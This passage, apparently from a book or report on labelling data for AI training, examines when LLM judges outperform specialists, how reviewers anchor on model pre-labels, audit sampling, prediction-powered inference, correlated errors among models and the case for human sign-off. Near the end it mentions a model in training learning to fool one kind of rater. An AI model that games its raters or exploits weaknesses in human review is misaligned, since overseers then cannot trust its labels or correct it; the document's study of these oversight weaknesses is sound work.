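Models also write better answers than many doctors do. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), 16 physicians from six specialties rated answers to 85 cases without knowing who had written them, and they rated every version of the AI system above the physicians' answers for both accuracy and completeness. Buckley and colleagues cite studies in which GPT-4 matched or outperformed physicians on diagnosis and treatment decisions, and OpenAI's o1 matched internal medicine physicians on emergency department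 cases. The best models are now far ahead of both, so they probably do even better against physicians.

On this view, the third premise is false because specialists are no longer more accurate than the model on the items they receive. A specialist who is less accurate than the model isn't worth asking at any price, according to the cost rule in "Deciding which items go to a person".

One objection is that answering well and judging well are different skills. Eight of the models in the Thai study also took the exam. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 out of 30 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but as judges they gave the three disputed answers similar average marks, 6.0 and 6.5 respectively.

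High scores may partly reflect lenient marking. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult published cases, the right diagnosis was among its top ten suggestions in 42% of cases, but was its first suggestion in only 12%. A marking scheme that accepts any of ten suggestions can give a good guess the same credit as sound reasoning, and a specialist should catch this kind of error.

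A program can check whether some responses are right, without a judge or a specialist. It can run code against tests or verify every step of a formal proof. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include, and a proof checker can't verify that the formal statement expresses what the user meant to ask.

A good reference answer can also reduce the need for specialists. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers graded answers to questions about statutes by checking them against the official answers and the relevant legal texts. Their grades agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and the paper notes that the grading was feasible without special legal expertise. An LLM judge agreed with the human grades 88.3% of the time and was usually too strict when it differed. Specialists are then needed mainly to write the reference answer. But the Polish medical and procurement exams show that a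 judge with a good reference can still miss serious errors, especially in material the reference doesn't cover.

### How to tell when a model is better than its graders

Agreement with specialists can't show that a model has overtaken them, because it counts against the model every time the model is right and they are wrong. A developer can learn more by looking only at the disagreements. If each label is either right or wrong, then whenever the model and the specialist differ, exactly one of them is right. On all the other items they are right or wrong together. The difference in their accuracy is therefore

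$$p_m - p_h = P(\text{only the model is right}) - P(\text{only the specialist is right})$$

In the Polish medical study, the judge and the experts disagreed on about 116 of the 743 answers. Rechecking only those answers would show which was more accurate. If the judge was right on more than 58 of them, it would be more accurate than the experts.

When a specialist and the model disagree about a label, it is hard to tell who was right. Sometimes later facts settle it, such as a biopsy that confirms a diagnosis. Otherwise the developer can show both labels and the reasons for them to a new panel of specialists, without revealing which label came from the model. The physician who reviewed the Polish disagreements could see who had given each label, so the review was not blind. Its results still suggest that the experts were right about many of the answers with false details.

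A blind panel would still share its profession's mistakes. If most doctors hold an outdated belief and the model doesn't, the panel will side with the doctor. Planted errors avoid this problem, because the developer knows the right label in advance. A specialist takes sound answers and changes a dose, deletes a warning or swaps one rule for another, and the developer counts how many changes the model and other specialists each find. Counting each kind of error separately would show, for instance, whether a model that catches wrong doses also notices missing warnings. The test covers only errors that someone knew how to plant, so the developer has to wait for outcomes to reveal mistakes that the whole profession makes.

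## What a person adds when checking a model's label

A specialist or a native speaker can correct a model's label only by forming their own view of the item. The fourth premise is that people still do this when they check a pre-label. But a reviewer normally sees the model's answer first, and people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Over-reliance is the harmful version, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong label they would have rejected working alone.

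*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises research on how people use automated advice, describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by confirming the worse response as the better one. In an error of omission, they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a reviewer who reads a model's praise of a medical answer may never look for a drug interaction that both leave out.

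### A simple model of checking

Suppose a reviewer adopts the pre-label in a share $a$ of cases and judges alone in the rest. If the model is right with probability $p_m$ and the reviewer, working alone, with probability $p_h$, the accuracy of the checked labels is

$$a\,p_m + (1-a)\,p_h$$

In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the model was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was least sure about, and a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. If a reviewer were as accurate as that majority but adopted the model's pre-label half the time, they would be right on 65.9%. The developer would pay the same price for half the improvement, so the cost rule becomes $(1-a)(p_h-p_m)L > c$, where $a$ is the share of pre-labels the reviewer adopts. At $5 a label, this reviewer is worth asking only if an error costs more than about $93, compared with $46 for a reviewer who always judges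 alone.

Anchoring helps when the model is more accurate than the person checking it. On the other 1,638 sentences, the model was right 92.4% of the time and people were right 82.2% of the time. According to the formula, those people would make the model's labels worse by checking them, unless they accepted every one.

The formula assumes that adoption is independent of correctness. In other words, reviewers are as likely to adopt a wrong pre-label as a right one, and as likely to do so when they would have been right alone as when they would have been wrong. Real reviewers may be able to tell good pre-labels from bad ones, and a second set of figures from the same study shows how much that could matter. Individual raters without AI help were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the model got right (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence) and on 61.5% of those it got wrong. Out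 of every 100 sentences, then, the rater and the model were both right on about 43, only the model was right on 17, only the rater on 24, and neither on 15. (The figures don't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

A reviewer who chose the correct label in every disagreement would therefore reach 85% accuracy, and one who always chose the wrong label would fall to 43%. Anchoring determines where the accuracy of the checked labels falls between these limits. On the 15 sentences that both the model and the person got wrong, checking can't help unless the reviewer learns something new. Such sentences are more common than they would be if the model and the person erred independently, because people also do worse where the model errs.

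### How suggestions change the labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report the largest direct test on subjective labels in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They hired 410 crowdworkers to mark the themes in quotes from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 quotes about health and vaccine decisions in New York, with 20 possible labels such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them gave it. Some groups worked without AI suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as a list under the quote or already highlighted in the form.

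The crowd gave 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels without seeing the suggestions, while groups that saw them gave between 81% and 87%. Assuming the suggestions never led a group to drop a label, they led groups to add roughly 70–80% of the suggested labels they would otherwise have left out. The share of suggested labels that all five people gave rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

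Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against each set of human labels. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's own labels were the same in both comparisons. A developer who tested a judge against labels people made while checking its suggestions would therefore greatly overestimate how well it matches independent human judgment.

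The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the speakers. The crowd found the motive "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes without them, and in 19 when they were listed under the quotes.

A majority vote among five people offers little protection against wrong labels, because all five saw the same suggestions. Yang and colleagues point out that people who share an interface can make correlated judgments, as related models do, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

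Some of the increase may have been an improvement. Annotators with 20 labels to consider will forget some, and a list can remind them. When Gao and colleagues compared Duolingo's routine labels with its later, corrected ones, they found that annotators had rarely applied a label wrongly but had often missed about half of the texts that deserved it. A model caught some of these omissions. In *JuICE*, too, people may have accepted the errors a model suggested because the suggestions were useful reminders or because they deferred to the model. For a subjective label, there is no answer key to show which happened. Schroeder and colleagues do show that the checked labels are no longer independent of the model.

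### Whether checking saves time

Developers show pre-labels mainly to save time, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Schroeder and colleagues found that people took about 54 seconds per quote without suggestions from GPT-4, compared with 66 when its labels were already highlighted and 78 when they appeared as a list. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful these were, which may account for the extra time. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, every form of AI help made raters slower, but these raters also had to rate the help.

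In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked DeepSeek-V3's labels for 24 emotions and other qualities on 40 fragments of Polish text and corrected those they disagreed with. They agreed with each other and with the model on 70–80% of labels. When they labelled without seeing the model's answers, they took about 50% longer and agreement fell only slightly. The team decided to keep showing the annotators the model's labels for another 160 fragments.

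The study is very small, and agreement can't show which labels were more accurate. Still, the small drop in agreement suggests that these two annotators were not relying heavily on the model. The time saving is also plausible, since confirming 24 yes-or-no answers is quicker than filling in 24 blanks.

If labelling from scratch takes 50% longer than checking, then checking costs two-thirds as much. In the simple model, a reviewer who adopts a share $a$ of the pre-labels regardless of merit adds $(1-a)$ times as much accuracy as someone working alone. Checking therefore gives more accuracy per dollar only if $a$ is less than a third. A developer who measures the hours saved but not $a$ can't tell whether checking is worthwhile.

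### What the reviewer gets to see

Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of showing the AI's work to people rating the 280 difficult sentences. Each version had its own group of raters, about 72 people on average, and a tenth group worked without help. The full display included search results, selected quotations from web pages with links, the AI's reasoning about each claim, its verdict and its confidence. One other version showed the AI's arguments for opposite verdicts side by side, and the rest left out parts of the full display.

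| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in that row.)

The quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict prevented about half of people's mistakes where the model was right, but turned about a quarter of their correct answers into mistakes where it was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out, and the overall gain over working alone was not statistically significant. Raters relied too much on the display even though it included several warnings that the AI could be misleading.

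Raters also relied too much on the model when they saw its verdict with only a confidence score. Seeing the verdict alone lowered their accuracy on the sentences the model had got wrong, but not significantly. The side-by-side arguments neither helped nor harmed raters, who may have ignored them because that version had about twice as much text as the next longest.

The independence assumption did not hold in these results, because people followed the full display more readily when it was right than when it was wrong. The formula predicts that adding a verdict that is right 60.5% of the time would lower people's accuracy below the 67.3% they reached alone, but they reached 69.8%. The quotations and reasoning probably helped them tell good verdicts from bad ones.

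The benefit disappeared with practice. In the later round, more experienced raters were right on 74.1% of the same sentences without help. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. With triage, majority votes were 88.9% accurate over the whole dataset when raters saw this display and 90.3% accurate when they had no help. Triage with quotations had reached 91.3% before that round, the highest figure in the study, but those raters included people from the earlier experiments, so practice probably explains part of that result.

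Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the model had got wrong from about 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the model's verdict and reasoning over-relied on them as much as before.

Whether to show reviewers the model's label matters more with triage, because triage sends people the items on which that label is a poor guide. Developers send these items to people to get a second opinion, and showing them the model's label makes that opinion less independent.

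### Which errors reviewers catch

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in which they knew every right answer. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Reviewers saw the table from the report, the suggested value and a short list of rules for what counts as correct.

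People caught 82% of the errors in which the value was garbled, for instance by two swapped digits, and about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the rules and could be spotted only by understanding them. In one table, the suggested value was right, but confirming it required knowing the difference between two methods of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of people accepted it.

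Nobody did the task without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the error came from anchoring on them and how much from the difficulty of the task. Many of these people might have misapplied the rule on their own. Either way, such reviewers would miss most errors of this kind, which resemble the wrong-rule errors in law and medicine that LLM judges also miss.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's. This group rejected fewer values, both right and wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they accepted more of the planted errors. In preference labelling, requiring a written reason only when the reviewer overrules the model would create the same incentive to accept its label. Requiring a reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees would remove that incentive.

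A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, so a few early mistakes may not make reviewers more careful. People with a more favourable attitude to AI missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a seemingly unrelated survey.

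The effort a reviewer puts into editing a model's label is poor evidence of independent judgment. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelled events in ambiguous videos, starting from segments that a model had marked. They moved boundaries, changed labels, and split or merged segments, but never deleted a segment. The paper notes that annotators may edit around the structure a model proposes without considering what they would have marked themselves. In preference labelling, a reviewer might likewise rewrite the model's explanation carefully but leave its choice of response unchanged.

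Wu found a similar weakness in written justifications in an experiment with 50 people. Participants chose the better of two responses in each of 20 pairs. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One had picked the clumsy but correct answer about Venus in the Lucifer pair, but when shown the false answer, praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

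People can write a sensible reason for a choice they never made. In the experiment, justifications for unnoticed swaps were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write. So a developer who reads a plausible reason next to a label can't conclude that the reviewer compared the two responses. This evidence is indirect, and the 91% doesn't estimate how often reviewers miss a wrong pre-label, because participants were shown the swapped text as their own choice rather than a model's suggestion, could no longer see the other response, and hadn't been asked to check anything.

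On this evidence, the fourth premise is only partly true. Reviewers reject some wrong labels and follow right ones more often than wrong ones. But checked labels shift substantially towards the model's, and reviewers are least reliable on errors that require real understanding. A checked label therefore deserves less weight than one that an equally skilled and careful person made alone.

### Annotators who use models themselves

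Hiding the pre-label guarantees an independent judgment only if the annotator doesn't ask a chatbot. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions. Nine of the surveyed researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

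These figures concern written answers. The rate of model use could be lower when people choose between two responses, since clicking a button takes less effort than writing a paragraph. It would also be harder to detect, because the researchers mostly recognised model use from suspiciously fast work or from writing style, and a click leaves no writing to examine. Some projects disable copying and pasting or show the task as an image, but Velutharambath and colleagues report that this reduces the problem without eliminating it. Warning people not to use a model may even give them the idea of using one.

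Suppose annotators used a chatbot for 30% of the labels they were meant to produce unaided on the 280 sentences, and the chatbot was as accurate as the model that drafted the pre-labels. Accuracy would fall from 71.3% to 68.1%, and the developer would have no record of why. If the chatbot shared the judge's biases, the human labels would also make the judge's mistakes look correct. This matters most for gold labels, because the developer uses them to decide whether the judge is good enough.

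When annotators use a model openly, as Skywork's did, the developer can record which model they used and avoid testing that same model on the labels.

### Protecting the reviewer's judgment

*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), a review of annotation tools, lists when to show people a model's prediction as an open question. Seeing the prediction may bias them, but without it they may waste effort on easy items. Triage removes much of this problem because the easy items never reach a person. For the items people do review, developers have several ways to keep their judgment independent, or at least to measure how independent it is.

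The most direct way to reduce over-reliance on a model's label is to have reviewers judge first and see the label afterwards. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this worked. Duolingo has its annotators label in this order, and a senior expert then reviews some of the cases where the annotator and model disagree. The annotator's label stands unless there is clear evidence against it. Gao and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say how much the procedure improved the labels.

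In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) recorded how people changed their answers after seeing an AI's. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students checked 50 knee X-rays for signs of arthritis. For each one, they gave a diagnosis, saw the answer of a deliberately imperfect AI, and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first answers were as accurate as in a separate session without the AI (60.4% in both), so the procedure didn't impair their initial judgment.

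Whether the second look helped depends on which labels are treated as correct. Judged by the public dataset's labels, students corrected 184 wrong decisions after seeing the AI's answer and changed 59 right ones to wrong. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the 50 X-rays and considered 23 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, judged by the new grades, students corrected 61 decisions and got 40 newly wrong, a gain of only 1.5 percentage points. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 uncertain images, where the AI, which was trained on other labels from the same dataset, steered students towards the dataset's labels. The new graders often disagreed with each other, so their standard isn't clearly better.

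When the students' first answer differed from the AI's, they switched in about 28% of the cases where the AI was right and 17% of those where it was wrong. These figures use the new graders' standard for what was right and assume that every change was towards the AI's answer. The students usually kept their first answer, but the wrong switches show that judging first doesn't make the final answer independent of the AI. A developer should save both answers, but use only the first to test the model.

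Having reviewers judge each item before they see the model's label saves no time, because they still do the whole task themselves. Showing them evidence without a verdict is a compromise that can raise accuracy, as it did for the less experienced raters in the fact-checking study. It suits items that depend on facts, such as a drug's side effects or the wording of a statute. It helps less when people disagree about tone or values, because a quotation can't settle those disagreements. The model also selects the evidence, so a reviewer who relies on it may miss anything the model didn't search for.

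Explanations are riskier. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation is therefore more likely to help when it points to the line of code that fails a test than when it argues that one essay is more engaging than another.

Hidden duplicates measure anchoring without preventing it. The developer sends some items to two people, one of whom sees the pre-label while the other doesn't. If people agree with the model at rate $g_1$ when they see its label and $g_0$ when they don't, then

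$$a = \frac{g_1 - g_0}{1 - g_0}$$

For example, if agreement is 80% with the pre-label and 60% without it, reviewers are adopting half of the pre-labels they would otherwise have rejected. With 200 duplicated items, that 50% estimate would be uncertain by roughly 16 points either way, and the extra labels would cost $1,000 at $5 each. The test measures how strongly the model influences reviewers, but finding out whether the influence is harmful requires gold labels for the items where the two people differ. The test also underestimates the influence if the people who don't see the pre-label secretly ask a chatbot.

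A developer can measure the harm directly by planting errors in the pre-labels and removing them after the check. The share that reviewers catch also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain, but only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose reviewers checked pre-labels for the 7,000 pairs in the running example and corrected 900 real errors. If they caught 82% of the planted errors, as people in Beck and colleagues' experiment did with garbled values, about 200 real errors would remain. But if the real errors were as hard to find as the broken rules in that experiment, of which people caught 31%, about 2,000 would remain. This test can't cover contested items, because they have no right label to falsify.

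The people in all these experiments were crowdworkers, students or a research team's own annotators. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists may be less prone to anchoring, and a doctor who knows the right dose has less reason to defer to a model. But *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review of computer advice in medicine, which found that wrong advice leads users to make errors of commission. The practised fact-checkers had also become more accurate than they were at first, but the full display still made them less accurate. A developer who hires specialists can test them with planted errors before deciding whether to show them the model's labels.

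## What human sign-off is for

Sign-off is a decision by a person or a body to accept labels, a dataset or a labelling rule, and to take responsibility for that decision. Reviewers who can see a model's labels miss many of its errors, so the value of their approval depends on its purpose. One purpose is to catch errors. Another is to have someone with the authority to do so settle questions such as whether an assistant should ever recommend hitting a pet. The third is to make someone responsible for explaining the result and correcting it if it does harm.

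### Three cases

A reviewer who approves 2,000 labels an hour spends 1.8 seconds on each. The raters in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues made about 25 ratings an hour, or one every 144 seconds. In 1.8 seconds a person might notice that a response is blank, but not that it gives the wrong dose. The reviewer also can't settle contested items, because they don't have time to notice which ones are contested. It would be unfair to hold them accountable for labels they couldn't read, and the manager who set the pace is more accountable. This kind of approval can even do harm if customers hear that a person approved every label and relax their own checks. The developer would learn more if the reviewer spent the hour on 25 items chosen at random.

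The second reviewer is careful but less accurate than the model. Overruling the model makes the labels worse unless this reviewer does so mainly when the model is wrong. The reviewer can still help find errors if their disagreements go to someone more expert instead of changing the label. Accuracy on individual items matters much less for the other two purposes. A hospital's medical director may remember drug doses less reliably than a model, and would be a poor choice for checking them. The director may still be the right person to decide whether the hospital's assistant should give doses to patients at all. With good evidence of the labels' accuracy, the director can also take responsibility for using them, as directors already do for scans they couldn't read themselves.

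In the last case, a committee approves a guideline and a model then applies it alone, so the committee catches no errors in individual labels. Its authority to settle contested questions depends on who sits on it. Being hired as an annotator doesn't entitle someone to decide them, and neither does expertise alone, as with the vet in the pet example. A company can reasonably choose its assistant's tone, because it loses customers if it chooses badly. The medical profession and its regulators have a stronger claim than the company to set standards of medical care. A community has a stronger claim than outsiders to say how an assistant should treat insults that the community has reclaimed. If a choice affects only the individual user, such as answer length, the developer can leave it to the user. In all these examples, the people who live with the consequences either make the decision or have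 some way to change it.

Even a well-chosen committee decides only the cases its guideline covers. The model decides unforeseen cases by interpreting the guideline, and the committee may never find out. The committee can therefore take responsibility for the guideline, but not for the labels unless someone regularly checks a sample of them and reports back.

### Checking the labels that nobody saw

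Suppose a developer draws 300 auto-accepted items at random. A careful person labels each one without seeing the model's label, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size. The size of the dataset hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. At $5 a label, the audit costs $1,500. An error rate of 1% would still mean 930 wrong labels among the 93,000 auto-accepted pairs in the running example.

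If 3% of those pairs are wrong, as the example assumes, the sample will contain about nine errors, and the chance of finding none is about one in 9,000. Finding nine would put the error rate between roughly 1.6% and 5.6%.

This calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, reviewers caught only 31% of the errors that broke a written rule. If an auditor did no better, a sample with no apparent errors would show only that the error rate is below about 3.2%. The audit also needs a right answer to compare with each label, so the developer should count contested items separately.

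Checking flagged items can't replace a random sample. In the running example, reviewers who sampled the pairs flagged by the detector in "Finding labels that are probably wrong" would find that about 18% are wrong, but they would learn nothing about the other 82,026 pairs, which contain 837 errors. If the detector shared a bias with the labelling model and so missed another 5,000 errors, the flagged sample would look the same. Reviewing only low-confidence items has the same weakness, and in the Google DeepMind study it left 125 errors that nobody saw.

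A developer can get more from 300 labels by dividing the sample according to the model's confidence. The most precise estimate of the overall error rate comes from sampling each group in proportion to $N\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $N$ is the number of items in the group and $p$ its error rate. Here is an example with invented error rates:

| Model's confidence | Pairs | Error rate | Simple random sample | Divided sample |
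|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60,000 | 1% | 193 | 131 |
| Medium | 25,000 | 4% | 81 | 107 |
| Low | 8,000 | 15% | 26 | 62 |

The divided sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 400. To get the overall rate, the developer has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the dataset, which gives 3%. A plain average of the three rates would give 6.7%.

The developer doesn't know the error rates in advance and has to estimate them from a small pilot or from the model's confidence. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) samples human labels in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after one or more models have made their predictions. But a model can be confident and wrong, for example when a label depends on unwritten cultural knowledge, so the high-confidence group needs a proper sample of its own. To show that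 this group's error rate is below 1%, the developer would need to check about 300 of its items and find no errors.

An audit can also determine how many of the model's labels to accept. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method in which each item has a known chance of going to an expert. An error found on an item that had a 1-in-100 chance counts as 100 errors. The method uses these counts to calculate an upper bound on the errors that each possible cut-off for accepting the model's labels would let through. The developer accepts labels until the bound would exceed a chosen limit, and experts label the rest. Candès and colleagues compare this to a risk-limiting audit, in which election officials check paper ballots by hand until they have enough evidence for the reported result.

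The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are bad, but experts may then have to label more items than necessary. Candès and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that is confident but always wrong on one group of items, and unsure but always right on another. Experts would have to label the whole second group, even though the model made no errors there. Like HyPAC, the method treats the experts' labels as correct.

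### Correcting an estimate with a few human labels

Sometimes a developer needs a number rather than a clean dataset, for example the share of a chatbot's responses that are unsafe. A model can label every response cheaply, but it may be too strict or too lenient. People can label a small sample properly, but the estimate will be rough. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by measuring the model's average error on the human-labelled sample and subtracting it from the model's overall result:

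$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j)-Y_j\bigr)$$

The first term is the average of the model's labels $f$ on $N$ items that no person has labelled. The second is the average difference between the model's labels and the human labels $Y$ on $n$ items that have both.

Suppose a model labels 100,000 responses and marks 12% of them as unsafe. People label another 1,000, chosen at random from the same source. They mark 95 of these as unsafe, while the model marks 125. The model's rate on this sample is 3 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%.

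The 95% confidence interval around this estimate is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the differences between model and human labels, and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the model's labels. With 100,000 model labels, the second term is tiny, so the width depends mainly on how consistently the model matches people. If the model and the people disagree on 50 of the 1,000 responses, the estimate is accurate to within 1.4 points either way. The human labels alone would give 9.5%, to within 1.8 points. Matching the precision of the combined estimate would take about 1,700 human labels.

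If they disagreed on 100 responses instead of 50, with the same 3-point difference overall, the margin would be almost 2 points, which is worse than ignoring the model. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving the model's labels an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. But a model with uninformative predictions doesn't reduce the number of human labels a study needs, because the formulas for that number in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet et al., 2026) then reduce to the usual ones for human labels alone.

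*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This is a problem for developers of the most capable models, who may have no better model to use as the judge.

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but doesn't change the individual labels. A developer can use it to see how bad a training set is, but a reward model trained on that set will still learn from the wrong labels.

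### Why a second model is a weaker check than it looks

Having another model check the labels costs far less than a human audit. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make different mistakes, and several large studies have found that different models often make the same ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one of these models acted as the judge, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would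 have given the same ones.

Kohli measured how much independent information a panel of judges provides. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

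independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On preference pairs from RewardBench, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors on the sentence task slightly more alike.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable answers to ambiguous questions. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, though this comparison favours people because their majority defines the right answer.

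Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how such a correlation affects a check by a second model. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2+\rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

In their example, one model is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on 0.5% of items, but correlated errors can raise this to 5%. With a correlation of 0.44, which Kohli found on preference pairs, it is about 3.4%. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, both models would approve about 3,400 wrong labels, while a developer who assumed independence would expect 500.

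Choosing a checker from another company did little to reduce shared errors in tests on 15 open models. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

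When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Each false claim in the test had a true counterpart, so false claims were much more common than wrong labels normally are. Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without human labels. For example, if two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, both have made a mistake. Contradictions like this proved that at least 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. But this check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

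Models from autumn 2026 show the same pattern. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Three LLM judges, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded the same items. When one decision model made its most confident errors, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated them, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and about 48%. Sending a decision model's uncertain items to an LLM judge was at most 2.7 points more accurate than using the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen in hindsight. The judges may not have been wrong every time, because human raters can follow conventions that the written criteria leave out, but a second judge would be no better at discovering those conventions.

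### The argument for sign-off, and the case for full automation

The argument that people should still sign off on labels has four premises:

1. Models share errors, so checking them requires evidence that doesn't come from another model.
2. Some labels depend on choices that no amount of evidence can settle.
3. Those choices belong to people who are entitled to make them, and being accurate doesn't entitle a model to make them.
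4. When labels do harm, somebody has to explain what happened, change the labels and bear the consequences, which a model can't do.

Therefore, the argument concludes, a person or a body of people should approve the labels.

A supporter of full automation can accept most of this and still deny that people need to look at labels. People are slow and expensive, and in Jain and colleagues' study they were less accurate than the model even after practice (82.7% against 87.7%). Models have improved a great deal since the 2024 model used in that study. Independent evidence can also come from software tests, proof checkers or medical outcomes, without an annotator.

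People's values can enter the labels through written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A model can apply those principles to millions of items more consistently than a crowd of annotators with their own ideas of what "helpful" means. The old method doesn't seem more democratic either, since a small group of crowdworkers produced most of the data at one stage of Anthropic's HH-RLHF project. A company is still accountable for its product when a model labels the data, so a reviewer's signature seems to add nothing.

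Jain and colleagues give three replies to the idea that AI raters could replace people. The first is about capabilities. Models are uneven, so people may still be better on certain items even if they are worse on average. A team of people and models may also be harder to exploit, because a model in training that learns to fool one kind of rater may not fool the other. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about abilities that are changing quickly, so developers have a reason to keep measuring where people do better rather than assume they always will.

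In another reply, Jain and colleagues argue that human values keep changing, that models are unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them, and that people are by definition more accurate than a model about their own preferences. The last point is true, but annotators usually judge on behalf of strangers, whose choices a model can sometimes predict better than the annotators can (see "Judgments on which people disagree"). The stronger reason to ask people, given in the third premise, is that they are entitled to a say even when a model could have predicted their answer.

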